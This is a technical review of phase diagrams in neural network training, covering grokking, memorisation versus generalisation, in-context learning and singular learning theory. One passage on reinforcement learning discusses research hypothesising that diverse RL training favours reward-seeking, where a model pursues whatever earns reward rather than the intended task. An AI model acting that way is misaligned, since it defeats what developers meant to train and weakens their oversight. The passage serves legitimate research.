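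In *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found the same regimes in networks with two hidden layers, but each layer has its own border. The axes of their diagram are γ₃, which describes the overall scale of the initial weights, and γ₂, which compares the last layer with the first. At γ₂ = 0.7 and γ₃ = 2.5, the relative change in the first layer shrank as the network got wider, while that in the second layer grew very slightly. One network can therefore be lazy in one layer and close to critical in the next. The evidence for these borders is experimental, with no proof like the one for a single hidden layer.

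### Composing functions or copying a pair

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether condensation changes the rule a transformer learns as well as the geometry of its weights. In their task, the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for the operations add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each input contains a number followed by two of these symbols, and the network has to apply the two operations in order. For 23 followed by 1 and 2, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

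There are 16 ordered pairs of symbols. Zhang and colleagues taught the network 14 of them correctly, left out (4, 3), and deliberately taught a wrong answer for (3, 4), subtracting 6 instead of 10. When the trained network is given (4, 3), it can compose the two operations and subtract 10, or it can treat the pair as a mirror image of (3, 4) and subtract 6. The training data do not determine which is right, so the network's answer shows what it has learned.

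The size of the initial weights had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues drew the weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ). (This γ applies to one layer and differs from Luo and colleagues' exponent.) For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. With small initial weights, networks of two to six layers tended to compose the operations. With larger initial weights, they tended to copy the mirror-image pair. The deeper networks with the largest initial weights did badly even on pairs they had trained on.

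In a two-layer network that composed, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, whereas in one that copied, it merged the two symbols, so that (3, 4) and (4, 3) were represented alike after that layer. The weights that control attention had condensed in the composing network but not in the copying one.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by complexity. A network that starts with small weights becomes more complex only as fitting the data requires it. A network that composes operations has to learn only the four basic ones and the planted exception, while one that ignores the order of the symbols has to learn ten separate mappings. A network that memorises every combination of number and pair has to store far more.

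The diagram shows less about variation between runs. For each seed, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two rules, then averaged over three seeds. A single point could therefore score well on both rules, and the diagram doesn't show how often a given setting produced each one. The learning rate also matters. Raising it or the weight decay made three-layer networks more likely to compose at γ = 0.5, in a variant that left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training.

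Zhang and colleagues compared two configurations on COGS, which tests whether a model can work out the meaning of sentences that combine familiar parts in new ways. After 20,000 training examples, both scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but the one with small initial weights and strong weight decay did clearly better on the new combinations. Because the configurations differed in both settings, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

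### Weight decay can stand in for small initial weights

Small initial weights make training slow to move away from zero. In October 2026, Xu, Lin and colleagues showed in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that weight decay can produce condensation even when training starts with large weights, deep in the lazy regime. They followed 200 neurons fitting four data points.

**Fitting.** The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The neurons still pointed in all directions. The fit was not quite perfect, because weight decay keeps pulling the outputs back towards zero. For a pattern in the data to which the network's outputs respond with strength Λ, the fraction that remains unfitted is about

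λ/(Λ + λ),

where λ is the weight decay. If Λ is 99 times λ, the network misses 1% of the pattern.

**Compression.** Weight decay then shrank the weights until about epoch 16,000. Smaller weights make the outputs less responsive, so Λ falls and the unfitted fraction grows. Weight decay alone only shortens a neuron's weight vector, but this leftover error also rotates the neuron towards directions in which it would reduce the error most. There are finitely many such directions, and the pull towards them strengthens as the weights shrink.

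**Condensation.** Once the weight sizes had nearly settled, the preferred directions moved only slowly, so the neurons could align with them. The angles between neurons in each group shrank roughly exponentially, and the groups were tight by epoch 80,000. Test error also fell late in training, as in grokking.

Xu and colleagues proved parts of this account under assumptions taken from the experiments, such as the assumption that neurons near a preferred direction stay on the same side of certain boundaries. They did not prove that the preferred directions match those of the function that generated the data, and in further experiments the neurons settled on more directions than that function contains. In a transformer trained on the number-and-symbol task, strong weight decay condensed the attention weights and greatly improved accuracy on the two pairs left out of training, but there is no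 theory yet for that case.

This result supports the view that settings decide the phase, but also complicates it. Two settings, initial size and weight decay, lead to the same kind of solution, which suggests that a single large-scale variable underlies both. But the network was lazy at epoch 447 and condensed at epoch 80,000, so its place on a map of final phases depends on when training stops.

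### Borders that depend on the length of training

The criteria of Liu and colleagues have this problem built in. A run that first generalises at step 100,001 counts as memorisation.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, calculated how much this matters. Like Xu and colleagues, they start from the error that weight decay leaves behind, and they show how it can slowly strengthen the features that a task needs. In their theory, the time to generalise is proportional to 1/(ηλ), with η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If training stops after T steps, the border between memorisation and grokking lies where

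η ≈ C/(λT),

with C a constant that depends on the network and the task. Doubling the length of training halves the learning rate at the border, and some networks move from "memorisation" to "grokking" although nothing about them has changed. The borders at strong weight decay are different. Beyond one value the useful features cannot grow enough to generalise, and beyond another the network cannot fit its training data. Neither value depends on T.

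Pracher and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, on a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The border of the memorisation region followed the predicted curve, as did the border in a smaller grid of transformers. The researchers fitted the constants to the observed borders, so the experiment tests the curve's shape but not its position. The 1/(ηλ) pattern in the timing is also weak evidence for the mechanism, because some linear models show the same pattern even though their features cannot change.

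Another proposal is that the memorisation border is a real threshold. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that nearly all configurations grokked at a weight decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. It conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical value near 1.0. If so, longer training would not make runs below that value generalise.

The results in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) fit the slow-clock account better. At every weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, 90 to 100% of runs grokked, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose. A twentyfold increase in weight decay cut the time about thirteenfold, which is not far from the inverse relation. Almost no run grokked below about 0.016, but if the relation held there, a run would need some 7,000 epochs to grok. Network size also shifts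 the borders between phases. At a weight decay of 1.0, a transformer with 820,000 weights grokked reliably, while one with 85 million collapsed into a state where all its attention heads were identical.

### What the settings leave open

Identical settings can still produce different outcomes, as they did in the bracket task. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their toy model. With just four numbers, networks ended up with various incomplete versions of the straight line, depending on the learning rates and even the seed.

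Defenders of the view can reply that phase diagrams describe probabilities. Luo and colleagues' theorems hold with high probability over the random initial weights, and only when the network is wide enough. Zhou and colleagues say that the borders are not sharp at moderate widths. On this reading, a border is a band of settings in which the proportions of outcomes change, and the seed should matter little outside it. The transformers in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* behaved this way, and so did the one-layer bracket networks trained with weight decay.

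That reply works less well for the deeper bracket networks, whose scores varied widely at ordinary settings. Part of the reason may be that the maps predict only whether a network will build new features and whether its solution will be simple. When two simple rules both fit the training data, as with brackets, condensation gives no obvious reason to expect one over the other. Zhang and colleagues could predict the rule from the initial weights because their two rules differed in how much the network had to learn.

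A phase diagram that gives each run one constant value for weight decay also leaves out when the decay is applied, which can matter as much as its strength. Defenders of the view can add axes for timing, training length and network size, but the view was appealing because a few settings were supposed to be enough.

A complete phase diagram would also need an axis for the data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* plots the four phases against learning rate and weight decay for the task of computing x^y modulo p, and repeats this for values of p from 97 to 1,997. As p grows, the memorisation region shrinks and eventually disappears, the comprehension region expands, and grokking occurs mainly at intermediate values. The same learning rate and weight decay can therefore lead to memorisation on one data set and prompt generalisation on another.

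## The view that the variety of the training data decides the phase

Raising p in that experiment gives the network a larger table, so the number of examples and the variety among them grow together. To separate the two, researchers use tasks in which a program generates unlimited new examples from a fixed set of sources. They can train one network on ten sources and another on a thousand, for the same number of steps. Networks tend to memorise the sources when there are few, and to learn a rule that also works for new sources when there are many. On this view, the number of distinct sources is the most important control parameter.

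Most of these experiments involve in-context learning, in which a trained network infers the task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:" can continue with "pain" without being told to translate into French. Task diversity is the number of different tasks in the training data.

### Two ways to predict a coin

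Suppose a network trains to predict the next toss in sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence comes from one of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other 0.8. The network then receives a sequence with three heads in four tosses.

The memorising predictor uses Bayes' rule with a prior that covers only the tasks in the training data. The 0.8 coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. If the two coins are equally common, the sequence came from the 0.8 coin with probability 0.94. The predicted chance of heads is therefore 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

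The generalising predictor also uses Bayes' rule, but its prior covers every task that could have been in the training data. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next toss is heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives 4/6, or about 0.67.

On the two training coins, the memorising predictor is more accurate, but it does badly on a new coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns nearly all its probability to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads with probability 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 61/102, or 0.60. The difference shrinks as the training set includes more coins. With a thousand coins spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two predictors give almost the same predictions, but the memorising one has to store a thousand numbers.

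### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared transformers with the two predictors on three kinds of task. In the first, the network receives the types of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball, which is the coin problem with more than two outcomes. In the second, it receives noisy input-output pairs from a linear function and predicts further outputs. In the third, it receives labelled items and labels a noisy copy of one, either from memory or by finding the label in the sequence. They varied the task diversity D and the number of training steps N.

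Their order parameter measures which predictor the network's output h resembles more. With M for the memorising predictor, G for the generalising one and d for a measure of the distance between predictions, it is

relative distance = ½ · (1 + [d(h,G) − d(h,M)] / d(G,M)).

The value is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. In the coin example, if the distance is the difference between probabilities, a network that predicted heads with probability 0.70 would score about 0.34.

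The relative distance, plotted against D and N, shows two large regions separated by a fairly narrow boundary. A phase here is thus a region of both settings and training time. Networks memorise at low diversity and generalise at high diversity. At intermediate diversity, a network first generalises and later switches to memorising, the reverse of grokking. The order can differ because memorising gives a lower training loss in the coin task, whereas in modular addition both solutions fit every training sum.

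Wurgaft and colleagues explain the map as a trade of fit against complexity. They treat training as if it were weighing two hypotheses, with

log-odds of M over G = c · N^(1−a) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b).

ΔL is the amount by which M's average loss on the training tasks is lower than G's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The file for M must include every training task, so K_M grows with D. The constants a, b and c come from fitting. An ideal Bayesian learner would accumulate evidence in proportion to N, but a neural network's loss falls as a power law during training, so here evidence accumulates more slowly, as N^(1−a).

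Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor, G. As N grows, the fit term grows and eventually favours M. The formula converts the log-odds to a probability p and predicts that the network's output will be the weighted average p·M + (1 − p)·G.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the outputs at some values of N and D, then predicted the outputs at others. They repeated the comparison for 72 maps with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. In linear regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variance on average. Their average rank correlation was 0.97 on the urns, and their agreement was 0.92 in classification. The predicted p also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the relative distance, which they had not used in the fitting.

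The formula also gives the time at which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^b − K_G^b) / (c · ΔL)]^(1/(1−a)).

More tasks delay the switch by making M more complex and by reducing its advantage in loss. The exponent magnifies the delay. If a were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time before the switch. On the urns, the measured switching times rose faster than in proportion to D, although the last two points departed from the predicted curve.

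The fits are strong evidence that two predictors are enough to describe what these networks do, though they cover only sequences from the training tasks. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because wider networks memorised more and the formula matches this only when b is refitted, to a smaller value, for each greater width. A predictor's file size also may not reflect how complex it is for a transformer to implement. Singular learning theory leads to a similar trade-off, with the local learning coefficient as the measure of complexity.

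In earlier work on the linear regression task, Raventós and colleagues held that above a certain level of diversity, further training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. But Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even above that level. In their formula, however, the switching time can become infinite if the two predictors become so similar that ΔL vanishes.

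### Markov chains and two thresholds

A later experiment suggests that diversity has two thresholds, with different causes. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (April 2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state, like a weather model in which the chance of rain depends only on whether it rained the day before. They randomly drew the transition probabilities for K ten-state chains, kept them fixed, and trained each network to predict the next state in sequences from those chains.

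Four predictors are possible, because a network can generalise or memorise, and can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs.

| Predictor | Information taken from the sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | The same frequencies |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows each other state | The frequencies observed after the current state |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | The stored table of the training chain that fits best |
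| 2-Mem | How often each state follows each other state | The stored table of the training chain that fits best |

(When several training chains fit about equally well, the memorising predictors average over them.)

The training loss falls in stages, with plateaus near the losses of particular predictors. Nearly all the networks began close to 1-Gen. Those trained on few chains moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Those trained on many chains stayed at 1-Gen for a while and then dropped abruptly to 2-Gen. Those trained on an intermediate number dropped to 2-Gen and later drifted to 2-Mem.

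Gibson and colleagues traced the connections inside the networks and found separate mechanisms for the generalising predictor, 2-Gen, and the memorising predictor, 2-Mem. A network using 2-Gen has an induction head. Its first attention layer attaches a record of the previous state to each state, and its second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. A network using 2-Mem encodes every neighbouring pair, averages the codes over the whole sequence into one list of numbers (a task vector), and uses that list to retrieve a stored table. When they replaced one sequence's task vector with that of a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain's table.

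Gibson and colleagues also explained the abrupt drop from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, using a simplified transformer with only attention layers. The drop depends on how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer attends to matches. Both strengths start at zero. Small statistical regularities in the chains, such as a slight tendency to return to the state before last, push them upwards. They grow slowly until the attention sharpens, and the loss then falls steeply. The plateau is therefore a gentle slope, which the network can leave without a lucky fluctuation. As the theory had predicted, when the researchers removed the tendency to return, attention to the previous state grew with the square of time instead of linearly.

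The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, separates networks that develop an induction head from those that go straight to memorising. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to a race. Suppose that the network's prediction is a weighted mixture,

prediction = ϑ · (2-Gen) + (1 − ϑ) · (1-Mem).

Training raises ϑ when 2-Gen is currently the better predictor, and the weights behind each part of the mixture learn at a rate proportional to that part's share. The mechanism that leads early therefore extends its lead, even if the other would have done better in the end. Training on more chains slows memorising but barely affects how long the induction head takes to form, so above some number of chains training settles on the induction head.

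They tested this explanation by changing the speeds. Slowing the learning of the induction head, with the architecture and data unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain each sequence came from raised it about tenfold. Across 64 seeds with 94 chains, some runs formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives one value of p for each diversity and training time, so it cannot represent this split.

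Above an upper threshold of data diversity, estimated at about 7,000 chains, a generalising network should never switch to memorising. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept generalising before their training loss fell below that of 2-Gen, and found that this time grew with the number of chains, K, roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². By that term alone, a network trained on 6,000 chains would generalise for 36 times as long as one trained on 1,000. The researchers attribute the threshold to capacity, since the network has to store the tables and retrieve the right one. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves tables cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

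The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no run is long enough to show that a network will generalise for ever. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. The evidence for the race between mechanisms at the lower threshold is more direct, because experiments that changed the learning speeds moved the boundary. This evidence also limits the claim that variety decides the phase, since networks trained on the same set of chains can memorise or generalise depending on how fast each mechanism learns.

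### A model with an exact solution

In a sufficiently simple network, the whole course of training can be calculated. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, did this in November 2026 for a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. Each prompt contains N inputs x with outputs y = w · x, followed by a new input x_q whose output the network has to predict. The hidden list of D numbers w is the task, and each of the P training prompts has a different one. (D is the length of each input here and no longer the task diversity.)

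The prediction is

ŷ = wᵀ Σ (W₁₁ + w W₂₁) x_q,

where Σ summarises the inputs in the prompt, and W₁₁ and W₂₁ are the parts of the weight matrix that training can use. When the prompt is long, Σ is close to the identity matrix divided by D. Setting W₁₁ to D times the identity and W₂₁ to zero then gives ŷ = w · x_q, the right answer for every task.

Because ŷ is linear in the weights, gradient descent in small steps obeys a linear equation. If σ lists the trainable weights, then

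dσ/dt = b − Aσ,

with A and b determined by the training prompts and the weight decay. The weights approach A⁻¹b exponentially, fastest along directions in which A has a large eigenvalue. Where the prompts contain no information about a direction, only weight decay acts on it.

With D = 10 and N = 100, Bai and Huang compared training on 10 prompts with training on 100. The training loss fell quickly in both cases, but the test loss rose with 10 prompts and fell steadily with 100. They separated the phases with two order parameters. One is the generalisation gap, (test error − training error)/training error, which is very large for a network that memorises. The other is the similarity between W₁₁ and the identity matrix, which approaches its maximum as the network generalises. As P grew, the gap fell sharply while the similarity rose and levelled off. They took a gap of 5 as the rough boundary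 between the phases.

They point out that this is not a phase transition in the thermodynamic sense, since they did not take the limit of large networks and data sets. The model also has no competing solutions, unlike the Markov-chain networks, which could settle into either solution at 94 chains. With any weight decay, its loss has a single minimum, so every starting point leads to the same weights once the data are fixed. And because each task appears in exactly one prompt, P counts the examples as well as the tasks, so we cannot tell from this model which of the two produces the change.

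### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many real tasks require both memorising and generalising, which this report has so far treated as alternatives. English speakers, for example, form "jumped" by rule but have to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when one network can learn a rule and store the exceptions to it.

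Each training input is a list of d random numbers. Its label, +1 or −1, follows a fixed linear rule with probability 1 − ε and is a coin flip with probability ε. Farné and colleagues call the coin-flip examples facts, and the training data does not mark which examples these are. The two error rates are the share of new inputs on which the network breaks the rule and the share of facts it gets wrong.

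The model has four main control parameters:

- the fraction of facts, ε;
- the number of training examples per input dimension, n/d;
- the strength of L2 regularisation, λ;
- an angle φ that describes how the network divides its capacity.

The angle φ applies to kernel methods, which correspond to an extreme form of lazy training in which an infinitely wide network keeps its random features and learns only its output weights. The angle is given by tan φ = μ₁/μ⋆, where μ₁ is the strength of the features' linear part, which can represent the rule, and μ⋆ is the combined strength of their nonlinear part, which can store exceptions.

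A purely linear network cannot do both jobs well, at any regularisation. With some nonlinearity, a kernel method recalls every fact as λ approaches zero. The question is what this costs in accuracy on the rule. For the squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues found that it costs nothing, compared with the best these methods can do, at the angle given by

tan φ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The best angle is about 46° when 10% of the examples are facts and 24° when half are, so more facts require a larger nonlinear part. The best angle does not depend on the number of examples. At larger angles the network can learn the rule equally well, but only with regularisation that makes it forget some facts. At smaller angles it keeps every fact but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common loss, the best settings for learning the rule and memorising the facts are close but not identical.

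In one case with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel methods with the squared-error loss had an error rate of 20.8% when applying the rule to new inputs, and one with the hinge loss had 20.3%. The lowest error rate that any method could reach was 20.1%. The gap grows with more data, relative to the lowest possible error. Once there are many examples, quadrupling them halves the error of kernel methods with the squared-error loss, but would quarter that of the best possible method. It is still unknown whether a network that also learns its features could reach the faster rate while memorizing the facts.

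Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs while memorising random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They then froze each network's features and refitted the output weights at different levels of regularisation. With random features, the weights that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Learned features in a two-layer network reduced this conflict, and those in a four-layer network removed it, so that the weights with the best test accuracy also gave every car label correctly. This task is easier than the theoretical one in that all the exceptions are cars, which a network can tell apart from cats and dogs, whereas nothing in the theoretical task's random inputs distinguishes the facts to be memorised.

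These results mean that a single scale from memorising to generalising cannot describe such a task. Its phase diagram needs two order parameters, one for learning the rule and one for memorising the facts, and has a region where the network does both.

They also suggest why models in the in-context experiments either memorised or generalised, rather than doing both. In the coin task, a third predictor could do both by giving half its prior to the two known coins and half to all possible biases. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it would favour an unfamiliar coin by more than 8,000 to 1 and predict heads with a probability of about 0.60, yet its loss on the familiar coins would be only slightly higher than the memorising predictor's. But because the training data contain no unfamiliar coins, its extra complexity brings no reduction in training loss, and there is little pressure in training to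 learn it. In the Rules-and-Facts model, each of the two abilities lowers the training loss.

### Variety in reinforcement learning

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common. Variety could be one source of such pressure, since training in more environments with the same amount of computation may favour strategies that work across many of them.

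A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a run has enough compute for 10,000 attempts, split evenly among its environments. A skill useful in only one environment is practiced in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. This assumes that the model already uses the general strategy at least occasionally, that reinforcing it in one environment makes it more common in the others, and that narrow skills do not carry over.

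The general strategy may be one that the developers don't want, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and does that, whether or not the task was meant to teach it. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary of the region where it dominates is nearly a straight line when diversity and initial rarity are plotted on logarithmic scales, so the diversity required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

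Van der Weij and colleagues verified their decomposition across different reinforcement learning pipelines, which supports using it to measure the pressures on a trait. The hypothesis about variety needs a more specific test, with runs that use the same amount of computation and differ only in the number of environments.

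## The view that phases are regions of weight space ranked by free energy

Wurgaft and colleagues measured complexity by file size and had to fit constants for how much it counts. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) derives both the complexity measure and how much it counts from the shape of the loss. SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which data update a prior distribution over the network's weights to a posterior distribution. Its phases are regions of weight space, and regions with a larger share of the posterior have lower free energy.

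### Why counting parameters fails

In the tiny linear network y = w₁w₂x, the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−3, −2) all give y = 6x. Larger networks have many more redundancies of this kind. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of regular and singular models. A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a non-zero rate (formally, its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both.

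For a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl. The posterior is then close to a bell curve, and the free energy after n examples is about

nL + (d/2) ln n + ½ ln det H,

where L is the lowest loss and H is the matrix of curvatures. The middle term is the usual penalty for complexity, half the number of parameters times ln n. In a neural network, some directions are completely flat, so det H is zero and the last term is minus infinity. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that this breakdown has the same cause as the ability of very large networks to generalise, namely the degenerate points where the loss does not curve in every direction.

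Counting only the curved directions doesn't solve the problem. If the correct function in the tiny network is y = 0, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is lowest wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. At the point where these two lines cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so the count would be zero. Yet most small moves away from that point still raise the loss.

### Complexity as shrinking volume

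SLT instead measures how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Take a solution w* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m, the multiplicity, is usually less important. When m is 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Watanabe's original coefficient covers the whole weight space, but the local version is more practical because, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, we rarely know the global minimum.

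For the loss w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is ½. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is ¼. With two weights, w₁² + w₂² gives a disc of area πε and an LLC of 1, which is the regular value of d/2. For (w₁w₂)², restricted to weights between −1 and 1, the area is

4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

so the LLC is ½ and the multiplicity is 2.

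| Loss | Length or area at ε = 0.01 | Length or area at ε = 0.005 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.200 | 0.141 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0.632 | 0.532 | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.016 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1.32 | 1.03 | ½ |

In the last row, the area falls by only 22%, although an LLC of ½ implies a fall of 29%. The logarithm causes the difference, which disappears very slowly as ε shrinks.

When the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, each coordinate gives a candidate value (h + 1)/(2k), and the LLC is the smallest of these. The number h is zero unless a change of coordinates has stretched the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, the candidates are ½ and ¼, so the LLC is ¼.

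A sum such as w₁² + w₂² needs new coordinates before the rule applies. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies small areas by |u₁|, so h = 1 and k = 1. The rule then gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series near each point), but they are hard to find for a real network.

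In favourable cases, the LLC is half the number of weight directions that affect the loss. The toy network of Chen and colleagues compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. It has 18 parameters, but rotating the hidden plane does not change the loss, so 17 directions affect it in the hexagon solution and the LLC is 8.5. The pentagon solution ignores one input, so three more parameters have no effect on the loss and the LLC is 7. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that the same kind of count, subtracting the symmetries from the parameters and halving the result, is exact at certain points in networks with polynomial activations.

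Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for few other networks. One is the deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Miki Aoyagi's formula for its learning coefficient shows that complexity can fall as the number of weights rises. In random examples that Lau and colleagues generated, the coefficient decreased as they added layers. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. Its bounds match the known values when there is one input, but can exceed the true values when there are more.

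Increasing a neuron's incoming weights and decreasing its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the curvature of the loss but not the LLC. This only multiplies the volume by a bounded factor, which affects c but not λ.

### From volume to free energy

Let the loss L(w) be the average of minus the log-probability that the network gives to the correct outputs. The probability of n training examples is then exp(−nL(w)), and the total posterior weight of a region W, before normalisation, is

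Z(W) = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior and the integral runs over W. The region's free energy is F(W) = −ln Z(W).

The volume law gives the value of this integral. Let L* be the lowest loss in the region and t the amount by which other weights exceed it. If m = 1 and the prior is roughly constant, the volume with excess loss between t and t + dt is cλt^(λ−1) dt, so

Z(W) ≈ exp(−nL*) · ∫ exp(−nt) · cλt^(λ−1) dt = exp(−nL*) · C · n^(−λ),

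where C does not depend on n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F(W) ≈ nL* + λ ln n + constant.

Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and the volume of the remaining weights shrinks like (1/n)^λ. A multiplicity m above 1 also subtracts (m − 1) ln ln n from the free energy.

This shortcut ignores the random difference between the loss on the sample and the loss on all possible data. Watanabe's proof accounts for that difference under technical conditions, which hold if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data.

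The posterior odds of two regions follow directly:

P(A) / P(B) ≈ exp(n(L_B − L_A)) · n^(λ_B − λ_A).

Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models. Here the same calculation is used to choose between regions of one model, so Chen and colleagues call it internal model selection.

### Two worked cases

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well and their LLCs differ by 2. The exponential factor is then 1, so after 1,000 examples the odds in favour of the simpler solution are 1,000² to one, a million to one, before constant factors. More data strengthens this preference. *Patterning* applies the same reasoning in reverse. The LLC depends on the data as well as the network, so changing the training data can raise the LLC of an unwanted solution.

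In the second case, the simpler solution has an LLC of 10 and the more complex one has 30, but the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.02. The higher loss adds 0.02n to the simpler solution's free energy, while the higher LLC adds 20 ln n to the complex solution's. These amounts are equal when n = 1,000 ln n, or at about n = 9,118.

| Examples n | Cost of extra misfit, 0.02n | Cost of extra complexity, 20 ln n | Posterior odds |
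|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 160.0 | 179.7 | 380 million to 1 for the simpler |
| 9,000 | 180.0 | 182.1 | 8 to 1 for the simpler |
| 9,118 | 182.4 | 182.4 | Even |
| 9,200 | 184.0 | 182.5 | 4 to 1 for the more complex |
| 10,000 | 200.0 | 184.2 | 7 million to 1 for the more complex |

The constants that this calculation leaves out would move the switch but not remove it. If they added 5 to one side, the switch would happen about 280 examples earlier or later.

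When the losses are equal, however, a difference in constants can still lead to a switch. Suppose that one region has an LLC of 10 and another has an LLC of 8, but the second occupies so little of the prior that its constant is higher by 15. The posterior favours the first region until 2 ln n exceeds 15, at about n = 1,800, and then favours the second. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls a switch to lower loss and higher complexity Type A, and a switch to lower complexity at equal loss Type B. Grokking looks more like Type B, because the training loss is already low when the network moves to a simpler solution.

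### Why the switch is a first-order transition

The free energy of the whole network is roughly that of its lowest region. In the second case above, it follows the simpler solution up to n = 9,118 and the more complex one after that. The curve is continuous at the switch, but its slope drops abruptly by about 0.018. This slope is the expected loss on the next example, which is L* + λ/n for a single region. The two solutions also coexist near the switch, each with half of the posterior at n = 9,118. Both features are characteristic of a first-order transition, though with finite data the change spreads over a few hundred examples.

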